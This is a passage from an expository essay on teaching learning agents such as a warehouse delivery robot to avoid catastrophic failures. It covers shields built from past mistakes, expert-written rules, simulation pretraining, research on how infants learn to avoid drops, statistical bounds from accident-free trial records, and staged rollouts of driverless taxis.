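A critic needs many failures because it works out for itself which situations are alike, but an agent that only has to avoid repeating exactly the same mistake can learn from a single failure. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* tests this with a filter that stores each catastrophic action, on a small grid where some squares occasionally contain lava. The agent can't see where the lava is, but it can tell which arrangement of lava it faces. There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, and the designers made each a separate kind of danger, so stepping into lava in one teaches the agent nothing about another. The filter still learned to handle the common arrangements quickly and never repeated a mistake, whereas every other algorithm in the comparison repeated one within 200 episodes. Ten agents that shared one list of mistakes found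 the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate lists.

A real robot is never in exactly the same position twice, so the list would be useless to it. *A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a person to generalise from each crash. Whenever a simulated car crashes, training pauses while an expert watches the recording, identifies the mistake, and writes one or more rules that forbid it and similar mistakes. If the car ran into the vehicle in front, for example, a rule might forbid it to accelerate when doing so would leave it unable to stop in time if that vehicle braked.

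The car faced six situations, such as merging, turning left at a junction and making a U-turn. Across five training runs, the expert needed 28 rules, and each run used 24 to 26 of them. The expert added most of them in the first 40,000 steps and about four per run later, after rarer accidents. The collision rate fell almost to zero, and in most situations the car earned more reward than it did under the other methods. When ten cars shared their rules, they had almost ten times fewer collisions than ten cars that each kept their own. A neural network used to generalise from the mistakes without an expert did better than an ordinary algorithm in most situations, but much worse than the written rules.

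Existing safety rules had missed some of the accidents. In one, two other cars collided at a junction and the impact pushed one of them into the learning car's path. A published set of rules for self-driving cars did not cover this situation, although the learning car could have avoided the crash by slowing down when it saw the first collision coming.

This is probably the best way to use a small accident at the loading dock. If the robot rolls off a kerb, an engineer can write a rule that it must always be able to stop before any drop, whatever the height. The engineer already knows that a dock is like a kerb but more dangerous, so the robot doesn't have to infer it. But the method relies on the expert to find the real cause of the accident. In the driving experiments the expert was one of the researchers, and nobody measured how often a less knowledgeable person would write the wrong rule.

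### Keeping mistakes to an initial phase

All these methods were in use by 2022, and none of them eliminated failures while the agent was learning its task. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) try to confine failures to an earlier stage. They first train a safety policy in simulation, where it can start from any position and fail freely. They then keep that policy fixed while a second policy learns to reach different goals. The safety policy takes over whenever the risk becomes too high.

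The method assumes that the physics are the same everywhere, so an agent that has learned to keep its balance in one place can keep it in another. It measures risk by the number of steps the safety policy would need to reach a safe region, averaged over the worst 10 per cent of predicted outcomes. It also measures risk by how close the agent will come to the point of failure, which gives the agent graded information before anything goes wrong, much as a small accident would.

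The researchers tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart and on a simulated drone. Neither system has an emergency stop, because both fail if the agent does nothing. Some runs had no mistakes, while the worst run with the cart had 27 in 500,000 steps and the worst run with the drone had seven in a million.

The result depended heavily on the first phase. One safety policy for the cart allowed no mistakes in three runs, while another allowed more than 25 in its worst run. Every mistake with the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over. Most violations in the earlier work also happened after the recovery policy had taken over. In a typical case, the separate networks that estimated risk gave very different estimates before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in such positions. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using these differences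 as an additional warning.

These counts are low for systems that can't simply stop, but they leave out every mistake in the first phase, which lasted at least 2 million steps. Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter, also from 2025, did better, but it too relied on earlier failures in simulation. Recent progress seems to come mainly from moving failures into a simulator rather than from learning more from each small accident in reality.

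### Whether small and large accidents share causes

Safety engineers have argued about small accidents for much longer than computer scientists have. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many companies concluded that preventing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

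This combines the claim that the ratio is fixed with the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes. The first claim has little support. The safety engineer Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original records have not survived. A single ratio is also implausible, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill someone than a paper cut.

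Whether minor accidents have the same causes as severe ones depends on which accidents one compares. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistakenly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Slips and cuts had little to do with the failures that lead to an explosion. But in a 2004 study of British railways, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf found that only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency among near misses, damage and injuries. Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of Dutch workplace accidents helps reconcile these findings. She concluded that minor accidents can provide information about severe ones if they involve the same hazard.

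This supports using falls from kerbs, but not scraped shelves, to teach the warehouse robot about the dock. But if the robot falls off kerbs half as often as last year, the company can't conclude that the robot's chance of falling off the dock has also halved, because the robot may have learned something specific to kerbs.

### How small accidents mislead

Some catastrophes have no mild version. Suppose a robot is half a metre wide and its centre of mass is 60 centimetres above the floor. It stays upright on a slope until the tilt reaches about 23 degrees, then topples. Practice at 5, 10 and 20 degrees would produce no accidents, so the robot might reasonably learn to treat slopes as safe. The car with 25 health points had a similar problem when its only signal was its own death, because the first 24 steps in a trap seemed harmless. A designer who knows about such a threshold can give the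 robot a measure of how close it is, such as its angle of tilt, but mild failures won't reveal a threshold that nobody knows about.

Small accidents can also teach an agent that accidents are acceptable. Suppose driving off a kerb saves the robot time worth 1 unit of reward, and the jolt carries a penalty of 0.2. The robot will learn to drive off kerbs, which is correct for kerbs. If it learns that the penalty is proportional to the height of the drop, it will expect a penalty 24 times as large at the dock, or 4.8 units, and stay away. But if its network predicts the same penalty for every edge, it will expect to gain 0.8 units by driving off the dock.

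People also make the mistake of accepting small failures that warn of larger ones. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damaged seals in shuttle booster rockets after successful flights. NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, although it was a mild form of the failure that destroyed Challenger.

A designer could prevent this by penalizing every small accident heavily, but the agent may then stop exploring. In the lava grid, the agent received 10 for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. Ignoring the small rewards for each step, an agent that died on 1 per cent of its attempts would do no better than one that stayed where it was. Two versions of an algorithm designed to avoid risk learned to barely move, and an ordinary algorithm with no safety features did the same in most runs. When the goal could be in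 any of three corners, every algorithm except the one with the filter stopped moving.

An overly cautious agent can have an excellent safety record while accomplishing little. In tests by Luo and colleagues, the cautious adaptation method CARL mostly avoided violations with the two running robots, but only because it made little progress on the task. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues eliminated mistakes with the cart by using a stricter threshold, but the cart then reached far fewer goals.

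The agent with the filter faced the same penalty of 1,000 but kept moving. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* explains that the other agents kept receiving penalties for the same mistakes until standing still looked best, whereas the agent with the filter received only one penalty for each mistake.

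## What children's learning shows about the three routes

Infants have much the same problem as the delivery robot. They begin to move around before they understand edges, and a fall from a balcony could kill them. Yet most children learn to avoid high edges without ever falling from one. For more than sixty years, psychologists have studied how they do this. Their findings help in judging the three ways of teaching a machine: giving it knowledge beforehand, letting it practise where failure is harmless, and letting it have small accidents.

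### How infants become wary of heights

The simplest explanation would be that wariness of heights is innate. In 1960, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested this with the visual cliff, a glass-topped table. A patterned surface lay just under the glass on one side and far below it on the other, so the deep side looked like a drop. Newly hatched chicks and newborn goats avoided the deep side as soon as they could walk. Most crawling babies also refused to cross it, even when their mothers called them.

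But those babies could already crawl, so they had had time to learn. *Infant Drowning Prevention* (Burnay, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) points out that Gibson and Walk didn't compare infants at different stages of learning to move. Later researchers did, and found that human infants aren't wary of heights when they start to crawl.

*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews this evidence. Mothers consistently report a period when their baby would plunge off a bed or a staircase if nobody stopped it. Within two to four weeks of starting to crawl, the baby avoids such drops. Laboratory tests show a similar change when researchers lower infants towards the deep side of a visual cliff. Infants' hearts slow down in this test until they have spent some time moving about, after which their hearts speed up.

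Age alone doesn't explain the change. *Early Experience and Emotional Development* summarises four studies, in which infants with more experience of moving about were warier than others of the same age. Moving around in a baby walker also produced wariness, and one infant with a physical disability showed none while unable to move about. The best evidence comes from an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Babies Learn to Fear Heights*. Over 15 days, researchers taught some babies who couldn't yet crawl to drive a motorised go-cart. These babies' hearts then sped up over the deep side, unlike those of babies who hadn't driven. Because the researchers decided which babies would drive, the difference is unlikely to come from some babies being more advanced.

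Falls don't explain the change either. Anderson and colleagues report a weak or non-existent link between an infant's falls and its avoidance of heights. Depth perception doesn't explain it, because infants can see depth two or three months before the change. A six-month-old stretches out its arms to land on the shallow side but not on the deep side, where it lands happily on its belly.

Anderson and colleagues think that infants become wary of drops because of how they learn to balance. When people move, the scene at the edges of their vision streams past, and they use this motion to stay upright. In one experiment, standing 13-month-olds fell over when researchers moved the walls of a small room around them. Infants learn to rely on this visual motion by moving around on their own. The usual visual support is missing at the edge of a drop, so an infant that has learned to depend on it may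 feel unsteady there. If this is right, the infant gets a warning before any accident, much like a robot that can measure its own tilt.

Researchers disagree about whether infants avoid a high drop out of fear. *Fear of Heights in Infants?* argues that they avoid it because they can tell they can't get down it with the bodies and skills they have. The difference between fear and this kind of judgment would matter for the delivery robot, which has to work at the edge of the dock.

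### A readiness to learn some fears

Evolution could also help a child by making some fears easier to learn than others, without giving it a finished fear. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in the 1980s by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, who worked with laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that weren't afraid of snakes. They showed the monkeys videos of another monkey reacting with terror, edited so that the same reaction seemed to be to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers.

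Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue found a milder effect in human infants in 2009. The infants looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one, but the voice made no difference with films of other animals. Looking longer doesn't show that the infants were afraid, and those who watched silent films reacted to snakes much as they did to other animals. Infants seem to connect snakes with other people's fear unusually easily, but they still need somebody to show that fear.

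A frightened face doesn't show which part of the scene is dangerous. The monkeys' readiness apparently biased them towards the right answer, at least for snakes. A robot that saw a worker recoil from the edge of a dock might associate the danger with the worker's jacket, unless its designer had given it a similar bias or many more examples.

Infants can also learn from danger that never turns into an accident. In *Dangerous Ground*, researchers showed 13-month-olds an animated character that jumped over trenches to reach its goals. Its movements were always the same, and only the depth of the trench varied. The character never fell, but the infants seemed to conclude that it cared more about a goal if it had risked a deeper fall to reach it.

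### Mothers' advice at the edge

A warning from a frightened parent may not be enough to stop an infant at an edge. In an early experiment on a visual cliff 30 centimetres deep, 74 per cent of infants crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none crossed when their mothers looked afraid. But Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) point out in *Decisions at the Brink* that 11 of the 17 infants with frightened mothers went over the brink before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass covering the drop.

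Karasik and colleagues tested 30 infants at a real drop, adjustable from 0 to 90 centimetres, with an experimenter ready to catch them. They first found the largest drop each infant could usually crawl or walk down.

| Infants | Average experience of crawling or walking | Average limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 crawlers, 12 months old | 4.3 months of crawling | 12.0 cm |
| 10 new walkers, 12 months old | 1.4 months of walking | 5.4 cm |
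| 9 walkers, 18 months old | 5.4 months of walking | 16.1 cm |

Each infant then faced five drops: 1 centimetre, 6 centimetres below its limit, at its limit, 6 centimetres above it, and 90 centimetres. The mother stood on the far side and either encouraged the infant to come or told it not to, in whatever way felt natural.

The experienced infants rarely crawled or walked over the two dangerous drops, whatever their mothers said. The 18-month-olds followed their mothers' advice only at the limit of their ability, where they had the most reason to be unsure, while the crawlers also followed it at the drop just below their limit. When experienced infants refused to crawl or walk over a drop, they often found another way down, such as backing down feet first, although none of the mothers had suggested it.

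The new walkers stepped off the 90-centimetre drop on 45 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 30 per cent when their mothers told them to stop. On drops 6 centimetres above their limit, discouragement didn't help. They tried to walk down on 64 per cent of trials when discouraged and on 55 per cent when encouraged. They had noticed the warnings, because infants in every group hesitated almost twice as long when their mothers discouraged them.

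This is a problem for any learner that relies on asking a mentor, because it has to recognise when it needs help. Experienced infants can do this. When researchers put slippery Teflon-soled shoes on 18-month-olds, the infants began to follow their mothers' advice even on shallow slopes. New walkers needed advice most but didn't use it consistently, and the experimenter had to catch them, much as a safety filter would. Six of the ten new walkers tried to walk off the 90-centimetre drop. That is a small sample, but an earlier experiment on the same kind of apparatus found a similar proportion, 63 per cent.

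### Slopes into water

Infants learn to avoid some dangers by crawling, but not others. Burnay and her colleagues built a platform 75 centimetres high with an open drop on one side and a tub of water on the other. Infants with more crawling experience were more likely to avoid both, and they behaved the same way at each. Of 102 infants, 30 per cent fell into the water.

The researchers then built a ramp that sloped down at 10 degrees into water 75 centimetres deep. Of the 77 infants tested on it, 62 per cent kept going until the water reached their chins. This time, crawling experience made no difference.

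Burnay and colleagues think that the infants had learned whether a surface would support them, not that deep water is dangerous. A gentle slope offers good footing all the way down, so infants who judge only their footing have no reason to stop. The comparison is imperfect because the infants at the drop were Portuguese and those on the slope were from New Zealand, and the two groups may have had different experiences of water. But within the New Zealand group, infants with more experience of moving about still didn't avoid the water. A delivery robot that has learned to detect edges could likewise fail to avoid a danger it reached by a ramp.

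### Practice with harmless scorpions

Some animals give their young a safe version of a dangerous task. Meerkats eat venomous scorpions, and according to Scientific Frontline's *Survival training in a safe space* (2026), adults first give the young dead scorpions, then scorpions without their stings, and later intact ones.

*Optimizing play for learning risky behaviour* (Rajendra and Gokhale, 2026) uses a model to work out when this kind of practice prepares an animal for real danger. The simulated predator has an energy level between 0 and 100. It dies at 0 and gains the chance to reproduce at 100. Safe prey always provides a little energy. Dangerous prey provides much more, but the predator catches it only with a certain probability, and after a failed attack it loses time and energy while it recovers. The predator learns by trial and error which prey to attack at each energy level.

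While the predator is young, it loses less energy from injuries than it will as an adult, but its environment is otherwise the same. When it grows up, it loses the full amount and may have to change its habits. Rajendra and Gokhale compared these predators with others that lost the full amount from the beginning, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times for each set of conditions.

When dangerous prey was common and the predator usually caught it, a long protected youth produced adults that hunted almost as well as possible. In many other conditions, it left them worse off than an unprotected youth, and more protection widened the gap. Injuries did less harm during protection, which probably taught the predators to take risks that were no longer worthwhile once it ended. A short protected youth was often better than a short unprotected one, even where a long protected youth did harm, so protection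 could speed up early learning but limit how well the predator eventually hunted.

Rajendra and Gokhale conclude that practice must resemble the real task and that, where the resemblance is poor, young animals should meet danger gradually, as meerkats do. This is plausible, but their model keeps the level of protection constant throughout youth, so they inferred the benefit of gradual exposure rather than tested it. The press account compares excessive safety to "helicopter parenting", but the paper's results are more favourable to protection. In almost all conditions, the highest level of protection helped in at least one way, such as faster early progress or quicker relearning in adulthood.

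Unlike a real animal, the simulated predator also starts again after it dies and keeps everything it has learned. The model can therefore show how protection affects what an animal learns, but not how a real animal survives while it is learning.

A robot's designer can avoid part of the mismatch. A meerkat pup that attacks a scorpion without a sting never feels how badly a mistake could have hurt it. A simulated fall from a dock is also harmless, but the designer can still give the robot the full penalty for it. Rajendra and Gokhale mention a similar possibility, that a learner in a protected environment could directly learn the best behaviour for the dangerous one.

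### Crossing a virtual road

Children's road-safety training is a closer parallel to a robot's simulator, because a child can step in front of a virtual car without getting hurt. In 2005, James Thomson and colleagues trained children aged seven, nine and eleven with simulated traffic on a computer and tested them beside a real road. The trained children missed fewer safe opportunities to cross than untrained children and accepted smaller gaps between cars, without making more risky decisions. They did just as well eight months later.

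In 2014, David Schwebel and colleagues published a larger randomised trial. They assigned 231 children aged seven and eight to practise in virtual reality, practise beside a street with an adult, learn from videos and computer programs, or have no training. They concluded that both virtual reality and individual practice beside a street may improve children's safety. The virtual training needed expensive equipment, and the street training needed a lot of adults' time.

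These trials are better evidence of transfer than most robot experiments, where the "real" environment is often a second simulator. But roadside tests generally record when a child would cross, because researchers can't let children walk into traffic. Trials of this size also can't show whether training prevents injuries, since serious accidents are too rare. The trials support using simulation to teach a specific judgement, such as whether a gap in traffic is long enough, but a child who judges gaps well may still run into the road after a ball.

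### Seventeen falls an hour

Toddlers have many more small accidents than any engineer would allow a robot. *Walking and falling* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that infants learning to walk fall 17 times an hour and are usually playing again within two seconds. In recordings of 563 falls in a playroom, infants fussed after 4 per cent of them and caregivers showed concern after 8 per cent. Infants move around just as much after a fall as before it, and they don't avoid the place or the toy involved.

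Ossmy and colleagues wanted to know whether such a low penalty helps infants learn. A higher penalty might draw infants' attention to their mistakes, but it might also discourage them from practising. The same baby can't learn to walk twice under different conditions, so the researchers used a simulated robot.

The two-legged robot was 57 centimetres tall. It started with a program that could make it walk very slowly, and training adjusted 24 of the program's settings, such as step size and how high it lifted its feet. It trained on routes taken from recordings of 75 infants, all 15 months old, during free play. The researchers sorted the infants into five groups by how their walking varied, and turned each group's recordings into a one-hour route.

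The robot earned reward for the distance it covered towards each point on the route, with a bonus for arriving early, and lost reward for overshooting when it was supposed to stop. Each fall brought a penalty of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 or 500, where 5 was the standard value in earlier work. After training, the robot walked for an hour on either the route it had trained on or one of the other four. The five training routes, five penalties and five test routes gave 125 combinations, and the researchers ran each one 100 times, for a total of 12,500 simulated trainings.

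On both familiar and unfamiliar routes, robots trained with no penalty for falling walked the furthest, and those trained with a penalty of 500 walked the shortest distance. The same two groups came first and last even on a measure that subtracted the standard penalty of 5 for each fall from the robot's reward in the test.

Lowering the penalty helped more on unfamiliar routes than on the familiar one, and this difference was significant in eight of the ten pairwise comparisons among the five penalties. When robots repeated the route they had trained on, those trained on more varied routes also tended to walk better than those trained on the least varied one.

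Even when the penalty for falling was zero, each fall reduced a robot's reward, because a robot that is getting up isn't covering any distance. An additional penalty may have steered training away from ways of walking that were promising but unstable at first. Very large penalties probably also made the results of each trial noisier, as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' analysis of cars learning to overtake.

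The experiment supports giving an agent plenty of low-stakes practice at a basic skill without punishing each mistake. It doesn't show that an agent learns to fear anything by falling. The robot had no edge to avoid, all its falls were equally harmless, and it learned best without a separate signal that falling was bad. A delivery robot that learned about the dock this way would treat a fall as a delay of a few seconds.

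A designer can keep the penalty for falls low and still use the falls as evidence. The robot can record each fall from a kerb as an example for its safety critic without losing any reward. Thananjeyan and colleagues already divide the work this way, using separate task and recovery policies.

Falls that do little harm may contribute indirectly to infants' wariness of heights. Infants develop this wariness after they have spent time moving about, and those who stopped moving after every fall would get less of that experience. Ossmy and colleagues also point out that most infant falls are caused by the infant's own body or movements, such as weak legs or tripping over their own feet. An infant who attributed each fall to the floor would soon see no reason to walk.

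### What repeated falls teach

Infants can learn from falls if the same thing causes them every time. Joh and Adolph (2006), in *Learning from falling*, had children and adults walk towards a pit of soft foam that looked clearly different from the solid ground around it. All five groups of children, aged 15 to 39 months, needed several falls to learn to avoid the pit, though the number of children who learned from a single fall, as adults did, increased with age.

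In a later experiment, researchers repeatedly tested infants between 10.5 and 15 months old, as they progressed from crawling to walking. Some consistently avoided the foam pit, while others kept falling in. Even those who kept falling behaved differently at the pit than on solid ground, so they had learned something about it. They apparently didn't mind falling in, which is reasonable when the pit is full of foam. But this means a learner can recognise a hazard after small accidents and still have no reason to avoid it.

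It's also unclear how much of what infants learn as crawlers they keep when they begin to walk. Adolph (2000) argues that infants learn about drops separately for sitting, crawling, moving sideways while holding on to furniture, and walking. If they feared heights in general, or knew that bodies fall through empty space, they would avoid a drop in every posture. But in studies of steep slopes, infants who had learned to avoid dangerous slopes as crawlers tried to walk down them once they began walking. Some even alternated within a single session, avoiding a slope when they started on their hands and knees and falling when they started on their feet.

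Some evidence points the other way. One study found that new walkers avoided the deep side of a visual cliff as much as experienced crawlers of the same age did. In the foam experiment, infants who avoided the pit also applied to walking some of what they had learned from crawling. The experiments with real drops and slopes seem to be stronger evidence, because an infant on a visual cliff can reach over the edge and feel solid glass. But the results don't rule out some general wariness too weak to stop a new walker.

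This problem is easier to solve for a robot. When its load or brakes change, engineers can keep the rule for stopping before an edge and replace only the braking numbers. Infants seem to have to work out their new limits by moving around.

Small falls may also fail to teach children how bad a large one would be. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research by Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph on toddlers deciding whether to cross bridges. The toddlers responded to how likely they were to fall, but took no more care over a large drop than over a small one. Kretch and Adolph ask how infants would know that a longer fall ends in a harder landing.

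Toddlers do take some account of consequences. In another experiment, 17-month-olds squeezed into openings that were too narrow when a mistake meant only getting stuck, but chose more accurately when it meant falling. They can apparently tell kinds of accident apart before they can judge how much worse a high fall is than a low one. A robot that had only ever rolled off kerbs would have to be told how high the dock is and why the height matters.

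### Serious falls and missing pain

More serious falls don't reliably produce fear either. In 1998, Richie Poulton and colleagues reported on about a thousand people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in the early 1970s. Injuries from falls between the ages of five and nine were more common among those who had no fear of heights at 18. Cautious children probably climb less and so fall less, so the result doesn't show that falling makes people braver. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear heights mainly because they have been hurt.

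Children who take risks in play don't necessarily get hurt more. A 2015 review by Mariana Brussoni and colleagues found no link between playing at height and the frequency or severity of fractures. It also found that risky outdoor play was good for children's health overall, although much of the evidence was weak. Most of this research compares children or playgrounds that may differ in other ways, so it can't establish that a child who falls from a low branch learns to avoid a high one.

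Children who feel no pain show what can happen when a small accident produces no signal. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six children from three families in northern Pakistan who had a rare genetic condition that left them unable to feel pain. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them, and most had had broken bones or bone infections, which people sometimes noticed only because the child was limping. The researchers had first heard of a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

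These cases support one of the conditions for useful small accidents, that the learner has to be able to detect them. They are compatible with the finding that the walking robot learned best without a penalty, because the robot still lost time whenever it fell, whereas these children lacked the signal that normally makes people stop biting or rest a broken leg. Pain also protects the body during an injury, so the cases don't show how much of the harm came from a failure to learn.

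### Where the comparison breaks down

Children have adults to protect them while they learn. Drowning figures give some idea of how much this matters. Burnay and colleagues cite an estimate that 32,070 children aged one to four drowned worldwide in 2019. The rate was 1.40 per 100,000 in the most developed countries and 8.55 in the least developed. There is no reason to think toddlers in richer countries are born understanding water better, so most of the difference presumably comes from fences, supervision, medical care and how close children live to open water. Children therefore aren't an example of agents that learn safely by themselves.

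Infants' bodies also make most of their falls harmless. Infants are light, close to the ground and slow, so according to Ossmy and colleagues a fall involves 18 times less energy than it would at an adult's size and speed. They also bend their knees, put out their hands and tend to land on well-padded parts of the body. *Head biomechanics of video recorded falls involving children in a childcare setting* examined 174 falls and found one minor injury, a cut lip.

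Infants' low weight and body fat don't protect them in every fall. *Mechanisms and Severity of Injuries in Infants and Children <2 Years* reports that falls caused 77.9 per cent of the injuries that one European trauma centre treated in children under two. Most falls can still be harmless, because a trauma centre treats only the rare ones that cause harm, such as those from furniture or an adult's arms. A delivery robot has its full weight from its first day and no body fat to cushion it. Its designers could start with a smaller, lighter machine, but they would have to check that what it learned still held for the larger one, because it might not carry over, just as what an infant learns by crawling might not carry over to walking.

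Children also inherit biases that took many generations to develop. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) describes a simulation of how such biases might arise. Most of the simulated prey evolved a distinct fear of predators, but the pressure to fear pitfalls was much weaker, even though many animals died near them. Pitfalls didn't chase the animals, they rarely killed the ones that were good at finding food, and there was food nearby.

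Evolution produces biases through the deaths of animals that lack them, so earlier generations suffered the catastrophes that prepared children to learn about snakes. Designers can use a simulator to give an agent similar biases with much less harm, including for dangers too recent for evolution to have addressed. Toddlers have no known readiness to fear traffic or swimming pools, for example, and adults protect them by holding their hands near roads and locking pool gates.

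## Combining the routes and judging whether the agent is safe enough

The company can combine the three routes for its delivery robot. A sensible order is to specify the known dangers, train the robot in varied simulations, allow it small accidents on the real floor with a filter in place, and then expand its work in stages with a person available.

### A working order

Written rules come first because a filter built from them protects the robot from the start of training. Simulation comes next, so that the robot has fewer accidents on the real floor and doesn't have to fall there to learn what it could have learned in simulation. The accidents it still has are more informative, because they tend to come from something the rules and the simulator left out.

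| Stage | What the company does | Result that should halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Known dangers | Engineers write the stopping rule, and staff list every other danger they know of | In tests away from the dock, the robot stops later than the rule predicts |
| Simulation | The robot trains on many layouts, floors and loads | The robot falls in a layout it didn't train on, or real braking lies outside the simulated range |
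| Small accidents | The robot practises at kerbs while the filter guards the dock and the people nearby | The robot rolls off a kerb for a reason the simulator doesn't contain, or enters the filter's margin at the dock |
| Wider work | The robot serves one dock slowly on dry days with a worker at a stop button, then takes on more docks, wet floors and full speed | The robot falls from a dock, or the filter or the worker has to step in more often than before |

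The test layouts in the simulation stage have to be new to the robot, as in Kenton and colleagues' lava tests.

After a halt, the robot should return to the stage whose assumption failed. If it rolls off a kerb because its brakes fade when hot, the engineers should add hot brakes to the simulator, retrain the robot, and correct the braking figure in the filter. A kerb fall with a familiar cause needn't halt testing, since the company is running that stage to collect such falls. Before each stage begins, the company should write down which results will halt it. Otherwise its engineers may explain away an awkward result, much as NASA did with the shuttle's damaged seals.

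In the last stage, the robot's speed determines whether the worker can help. If the worker takes a second to react, a robot at full speed travels 1.5 metres first, which is more than its stopping distance. At 0.3 m/s it travels only 30 centimetres.

### What a clean record proves

Before widening the robot's work, the company will want to know how many trips without a fall are enough. Suppose every trip has the same unknown probability p of ending in a fall, and the trips are independent. The chance of n trips in a row without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

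(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The company needs about 300,000 trips without a fall to claim fewer than one fall in 100,000 trips. One robot making 100 trips a day would take just over eight years, and 20 robots would take 150 days. After 1,000 clean trips, the company can rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

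The robot may be much safer than the bound. The record shows only that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing the same number of trips without a fall. If there is one fall, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company would need about 474,000 trips to support the same claim. Supporting the accident rate of one in a billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest for driving would take 3 billion trips without an accident.

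The calculation also assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose one trip in 1,000 crosses a wet floor, so that 300,000 trips without a fall include about 300 wet ones. For wet trips alone, the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. If winter then makes a tenth of all trips wet, the robot's record is consistent with one fall in 1,000 trips, which is 100 times the rate the company thought it had ruled out. Trips also may not be independent. Twenty robots that cross the same dry floor on the same morning provide less evidence than 20 robots in different conditions.

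A new policy normally resets the count of clean trips to zero, even if it does better than the old one on average, because it may fail in a new way. Tangri and Calliess's reweighting method can preserve part of the old record. If a fall is at most 2.72 times as likely under the new policy, 300,000 clean trips by the old policy support the same bound as about 110,000 by the new one. After a second update of the same size, they support the same bound as only about 40,000. Tangri and Calliess's system empties its store of records and starts again each time a new policy takes over. They also require that the records used to test a new policy played no part in training or choosing it, since a policy fitted to those records could pass by luck.

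### Getting more from fewer trials

Falls are rare on ordinary trips, so testers can learn about them faster by searching a simulator for failures. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a program to predict which situations would make an agent fail. A good agent fails too rarely to supply many examples, so they trained the program on examples from related but weaker agents, then concentrated their tests on the situations it picked out. In simulated driving and humanoid control, they found failures and estimated failure rates many times faster than with random tests. The method relies on the finished agent failing in the same kinds of situations as the weaker ones.

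Newer simulators generate a whole stream of traffic, so dangerous situations can arise without anyone scripting them. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a test of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 test runs, which took 936 hours, the software crashed about 4.2 times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every other road user, so the crashes came from bad decisions rather than errors in perception. But the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. If the simulated drivers were more reckless than real ones, they could account for part of the gap between the software and human drivers.

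A search that finds a failure gives the engineers something definite to fix, but finding none is much weaker evidence about whether the agent is safe, because the search may have missed a failure or the simulator may be unable to produce it.

Reweighting, which corrects for oversampled dangers in a simulator, works for real trips too. If the robot falls only on wet floors, and one trip in 1,000 is wet, then 300 wet trips without a fall give the same upper bound on the fall rate as 300,000 ordinary ones, because 3/300 × 1/1,000 is 1 in 100,000. The company could wet part of an aisle, mark a line across it to stand for the edge, and finish the test in a few days. But if one trip in 100 is actually wet, the bound is ten times as high, and if the robot can also fall on dry floors, the company has to test those separately.

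Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has also concentrated on rare events. According to Waymo, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The test assumes that the remaining driver would have behaved the same way. It also covers only human mistakes, so it can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

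The company can also count precursors, events that often come before a fall but are far more common. Suppose the robot brakes hard near the edge once in 1,000 trips, and one hard stop in 100 ends in a fall. In 30,000 trips, the robot would probably never fall but would brake hard about 30 times, enough for a rough estimate of the rate of hard stops. Multiplying that rate by 1/100 gives an estimated fall rate of one in 100,000 trips.

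The 1/100 has to be estimated from another source, such as a simulator or an older robot, and it has to stay the same. It may change whenever the policy does. If the company rewards the robot for braking gently, for example, hard stops may become rarer only because the robot now fails to brake when it should. Precursors also have to involve the same hazard as the catastrophe, just as small accidents do. Counting hard stops at the edge doesn't measure the risk that a lorry pulls away while the robot is boarding.

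### The record of driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best available field test of the combined approach. Their operators restrict them to approved places and conditions, train and test them in simulation, and record many minor collisions on real roads. In February, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and billions of miles in simulation.

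The operators also expand in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes how Waymo began in a newer city with staffed cars, then ran empty ones, and then admitted the public. Tesla recently took a much smaller step in Austin, extending its robotaxis' hours from 10 to 11 p.m., according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Elon Musk explained that the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night.

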